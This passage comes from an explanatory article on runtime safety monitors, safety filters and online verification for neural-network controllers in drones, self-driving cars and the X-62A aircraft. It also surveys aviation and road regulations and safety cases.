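If the switch rejects the network's command, the backup supplies one instead. A cart that starts within 0.8 metres of the mark then always stays within 0.8 metres, because the switch accepts a command only if it keeps the next position within that distance, and the backup brings the cart to within 0.7 metres. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so with such a switch MAVLab could have retrained its controller between heats without repeating the proof.

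The design fails if the switch comes too late. Suppose the switch looks only at the cart's present position and intervenes beyond 0.8 metres. At 0.79 metres the network may still push outwards with full force, which puts the cart at 1.69 metres, where the backup is too weak to bring it back. A switch that ignores the proposed command has to act while the worst possible command is still recoverable, so it needs

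1.5x + 0.5 < 1,

which means taking over at a third of a metre. A switch that looks ahead but reacts one step late needs the same margin. The earlier the switch acts, the smaller the region in which the network is of any use. For a racing drone, which gains its speed by flying close to its limits, a cautious switch might take over for much of the lap.

### The smallest safe change

A safety filter intervenes more gently. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe a filter that issues the command u that minimises

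‖u_des − u‖²

among all commands that meet the safety conditions, where u_des is the command the network wants. If u_des is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose the cart is at 0.6 metres and the network outputs +0.3, which would take it to 1.2 metres. The safety condition allows nothing above −0.1, so the filter issues −0.1 and the cart ends at 0.8 metres. The Simplex switch would have issued −0.5. In continuous time, the safety condition is usually defined by a barrier function.

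A filter can only choose among commands that exist. If a disturbance can push the cart by up to w metres at each step, the controller can keep it within X metres of the mark only if

1.5X − 0.5 + w ≤ X, or X ≤ 1 − 2w.

With pushes of 0.1 metres, X can be 0.8. With pushes of 0.4 metres it shrinks to 0.2, and at 0.5 metres no safe region remains. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a plane can still be at the minimum safe distance from its leader but closing so fast that no command can prevent a collision. The filter therefore has to keep the plane from getting into that situation.

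Finding the set of recoverable states is the difficult part for a real aircraft. Guardrails, a filter that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, computes the answer during flight. It simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees, and calculates the margin

m = min( lowest value of h during the manoeuvre, value of h_b at its end ).

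The function h is negative if the aircraft breaks a limit, and h_b is negative if the manoeuvre has not reached a condition that the aircraft can maintain. A margin of zero or more means that turning now would keep the aircraft safe. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, m)).

Far from every limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies freely. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how early the backup's influence begins. This mixture takes much less computation than an optimisation at every step, but it does not make the smallest possible change.

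### Checking each plan before the car follows it

A self-driving car usually plans its path a few seconds ahead, and a monitor can check the whole path. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed such a method in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). The planner, which may be a network, proposes a path. The verifier computes every place that other road users could occupy at each moment if they obey the traffic rules. It also looks for a fallback that starts partway along the path and brings the car to a safe stop. The car follows the new path only if the fallback and the part of the path leading to it avoid all those places. If the check fails, the car follows the last fallback that passed.

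Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian who could step into its lane within half a second. The car can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 6.25 metres to stop. Every half second, the planner proposes driving on for another half second, which takes 5 metres. The verifier accepts the plan only if the car could complete it and then stop before reaching the pedestrian, which takes 11.25 metres in total. It therefore accepts the plan at 15 metres from the pedestrian and rejects it at 10 metres. The previous check had shown that the car could still stop in time from there, so it brakes and stops 3.75 metres short of the pedestrian.

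The method guarantees "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. Pek and colleagues tested it on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users, which is a demanding test of whether the safety layer works regardless of the planner. According to the university's own account (TUM, 2020), the tests were simulations and showed no loss of driving performance. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had earlier demonstrated online checks of reachable sets on a real car.

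A safe stop is not always available. A car can safely stop for a pedestrian, but it would be in danger if it stopped on a level crossing or in rising floodwater. A drone flying over a crowd has nowhere safe to land.

The check also depends on what the car perceives. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) allows for uncertain measurements, so the verifier can enlarge the region around a pedestrian whose position is uncertain. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, however, there is no region to enlarge, and the verifier can approve a path straight through that person.

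All these designs can approve an unsafe command when the state estimate is wrong. Suppose the cart is at 0.8 metres but its sensor reads 0.5, and the network proposes no push. The switch predicts a position of 0.75 metres and accepts the proposal, but the cart moves to 1.2 metres and is lost. Similarly, a monitor on MonoRace that used the Kalman filter's estimate would have approved the commands that flew the drone into a gate after its accelerometer failed.

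Giving the monitor its own sensor helps if that sensor fails at different times from the main one. If the main camera and a second sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. The second sensor adds nothing when low sun blinds both, which is when the car needs it. MAVLab's later check needed no second sensor because it compared the measured acceleration with a prediction from a model of the drone's physics, which served as the independent source.

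### Checking a certificate during operation

A monitor can also use a barrier function that is too large to verify in advance. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that a machine visits only a tiny part of its state space, so most of the work in a full proof concerns states it will never reach. Their monitor computes the region the machine could reach within a chosen time, using only the known limits on the controller's commands. If that region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier conditions on the part of the barrier function's boundary that lies inside the region. A failed check raises a warning or starts a fallback.

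The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a command every 0.1 seconds. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network tested. For one certificate, a network with eight layers of 16 units, an offline verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor found a fault in that certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 runs when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Some of those warnings probably concern states the satellite would never have entered, because the computed region of possible states grows with the time ahead.

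Henzinger and colleagues' theorem requires every check to finish within its time slot, which an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not guarantee. They also warn that a fallback may react too late if the machine is already near the edge of the certified region. They recommend the monitor as a complement to verification before use. If a machine has a reliable way to stop, the monitor could still make an unfinished proof useful.

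### The X-62A

The most prominent aircraft to fly under learned controllers with such safeguards is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. In December 2022, as part of a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency, learned controllers from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (DARPA, 2023) flew it with a safety pilot on board. The programme manager said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that the flights revealed no major problems but did show some differences from simulation. In September 2023, the aircraft flew the first mock dogfight between a learned controller and a human in a real F-16.

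The Air Force accepted these flights without a proof about the networks. It relied on a late-1990s system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the school installed new computers for machine learning in 2022 but left the safety trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the controllers "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

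This is the Simplex design with a human pilot as the last part of the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues explain that experiments on the X-62A stay within a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than the aircraft can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover after the aircraft exceeds a limit.

The arrangement let the developers change their software quickly while the safety trips stayed the same. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

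Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the learned controller during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but Kohler does not report the number of automatic safety trips or how often pilots intervened on the other flights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, so a pilot's reaction could not have been the main protection against a collision. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA says its researchers trained and tested the controllers for collision avoidance. The Debrief quotes the school's commandant as saying that the controllers broke none of the training rules, but neither claim comes with data an outsider could check.

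#### A safety filter in flight

Guardrails also flew on the X-62A in September 2024, supervising a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, it kept the aircraft above an altitude floor, below a ceiling and on the permitted side of a virtual fence. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

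Guardrails never commanded more than the 4 g limit set for the pilot, but the measured acceleration exceeded it by a fraction of a g. Limiting the command is provably enough in the model, where the aircraft approaches the commanded acceleration smoothly and never overshoots, but the real aircraft's response is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the response.

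In the flights, the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. It also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Additional limits on pitch and on the angle of the wings to the airflow might prevent this. The model leaves out changes in airspeed, and none of the existing limits concerned airspeed, so Guardrails could enforce every limit while the aircraft slowed down.

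*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports no flight in which Guardrails supervised a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a related filter, based on barrier functions, supervised a network trained by reinforcement learning as it flew a detailed model of the X-62A. The filter prevented constraint violations after the researchers tuned it.

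Flights with learned controllers have continued. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, but it gives no measured results for them. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 interceptions of a live target over eight flights by a controller using infrared sensor data.

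This record supports experimental flights by trained crews in reserved airspace. But a delivery drone has no safety pilot, and a passenger aircraft can't give up a large part of its flight envelope as a safety margin.

### What aviation rules ask for

Civil aviation authorities approve conventional flight software under the DO-178C standard. Developers write requirements, trace each one to the code, test the code against them and show that the tests exercised every part of the code. The more severe the consequences of a failure, the more evidence developers need.

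A neural network fits this scheme badly. Its code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, so a few tests can exercise every line. The weights determine its behaviour, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C requires. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests for A380 software. Under DO-333, the analysis must be sound, the developer must justify its assumptions, and some tests on the real computer are still necessary. The supplement does not solve the problem of stating what a neural network is required to do.

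SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It was still a draft in 2025. The drafts describe a development process that runs from the choice of training data to the finished product. The first version concentrates on networks trained by supervised learning before use, so a later version would have to cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as Swift and MonoRace.

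The standards body ASTM has published practice F3269 for simpler drones and other aircraft with functions too complex to verify. It describes how to bound such a function with a runtime monitor and verified fallbacks, and is aviation's closest thing to an official description of the Simplex approach.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal, which is not yet binding, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them under human oversight (Level 2). A drone that flies itself without supervision would belong to Level 3, which the proposal does not cover. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to adapt the general framework to the separate fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*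 (2025).

EASA (2026) explained its approach in a paper for an aviation conference in September 2026. Developers should define what the system is for and where it may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test the system's robustness and monitor it after deployment. The amount of evidence should match the risk. The paper does not mention formal proof, which EASA and the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace had studied as a source of evidence in 2023. EASA insists that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An applicant who relied on a safety pilot, as the X-62A programme did, would have to show that the pilot could realistically take over in time.

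### What road rules ask for

In most of the world outside North America, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it sells a type of vehicle. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention. It contains one requirement that a verifier could use almost as written. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

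v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. For a car that is 10 metres per second slower, this comes to 1.18 seconds. The rule also requires the other car to hold its speed and to have been visibly moving sideways for 0.72 seconds. Authorities check compliance through tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers would need a safety management system, a safety case, tests, and reports on how the vehicles perform in service.

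In 2022 the European Union adopted its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, which initially limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. The regulation gives an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of 3/p, demonstrating that through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Approval therefore also has to rest on simulation, analysis and audits.

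American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts but include no test of how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall once a defect appears, as it did with Waymo and Tesla. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case and safety management.

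Industry standards go into more detail than these laws. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ranks functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. Developers may divide a safety requirement among components. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) does this for a self-driving race car. A "Supervisor" built to ASIL D checks the paths from a planner that meets no ASIL level, so the team can update the planner often without building all of it to ASIL D.

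ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without any fault, for example when a working camera mistakes a reflection for a lane marking. Developers have to find the situations that trigger such errors and reduce the number that remain unknown. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and calls for an argument that the remaining risk from AI errors is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and an independent assessment of it.

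| Rule or standard | Status | Place of formal proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DO-178C with DO-333 | in use | optional, can replace some reviews and tests |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | draft in 2025 | not a condition in the drafts, possible evidence |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposed November 2025 | not mentioned in EASA's 2026 paper |
| UN Regulation 157 | in force | not required, the maker chooses its analyses |
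| UN regulation on automated driving | draft, vote due June 2026 | not required, possible evidence in the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force | not required, the maker chooses its analyses |
| US federal safety standards | in force | not mentioned |
| ISO 26262 | voluntary standard | recommended for software units at ASIL C and D |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary standards | not required, possible evidence |
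| UL 4600 | voluntary standard | not required, possible evidence |

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides its main claim into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support directly. British regulators made safety cases standard for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

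For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars hardly ever pass a school bus while the bus's stop arm is out. The car can do so because it fails to detect the signals, because its software decides to drive on, or because a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. If these are the only ways, the probability of a violation at each bus is at most

p_detect + p_decide + p_assist.

Each term needs a different kind of evidence. A test on 30,000 representative encounters without a missed signal supports a p_detect below one in 10,000. A formal proof that the decision software keeps the car stopped whenever it has detected the signals makes p_decide zero, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A rule that the assistant cannot overrule the car's own detection removes p_assist. The proof is useful because it eliminates one term, but it cannot support the claim alone because the other two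 terms remain in the sum.

The argument covers only the causes on its list. A new software release can add an unlisted cause, as Waymo's did when its prediction software began to report that the car was blocking the bus. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. The first citation for passing a school bus would count against the claim, and the company would have to revise the argument without waiting for an injury.

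The people who write a safety case can also be too easily convinced by it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been prepared shortly before. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed the hazard, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Robotaxi companies face the same temptation to assume their system is safe, because the company that wants to deploy a system normally writes its safety case.

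### Should proof be a condition of deployment?

Li and colleagues hold that safety-critical uses require guarantees that testing cannot provide, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want every guarantee to come with an explicit world model, specification and verifier. Both positions stem from a distrust of evidence that the developer selects. In a safety case, the developer can support a weak claim with whatever tests are available, while a proof of a fixed property either succeeds or fails. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) write on behalf of a working group of the engineering society IEEE. They call "justified confidence" imperative for safety-critical use and describe verification as the way to establish it. Engineers often count testing and review as verification, so this statement does not amount to a demand for proof.

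Supporters of safety cases and monitoring answer that a compulsory proof would favour properties that are easy to prove. A company could prove that its car keeps its distance when every measurement is perfect and learn nothing about the camera. Requiring a proof for every release would also delay corrections. Waymo sent out its first school-bus correction ahead of schedule, and any extra step would have left the faulty software on the road longer. EASA's principle that effort should match risk leads to a similar position, that a regulator should ask for a proof only where it would reduce an important doubt.

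A runtime monitor also needs a proof, so monitoring is closer to full verification than it appears. If nobody has shown that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might activate it, the uncertainty has only moved from the controller to the fallback. Singletary and colleagues write that developers can use Guardrails to deploy new control algorithms "without additional safety risks". Their flights support a weaker claim, since the aircraft exceeded a limit that it could not exceed in the model.

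The main disagreement is about machines that lack a good fallback or a reliable estimate of their surroundings. The Air Force could tolerate an unproven network in the X-62A because the aircraft had altitude to spare, a pilot on board and limits that its own instruments could measure. A robotaxi can usually stop, but it depends on cameras and other sensors to detect when it should. A fast drone above people may have neither a good fallback nor a reliable estimate of its surroundings. Where a monitor and fallback exist, a regulator could require proof that they work and statistical evidence for the sensors they rely on. Where no fallback exists, the regulator would have to require much more evidence about the network itself or refuse permission to fly.
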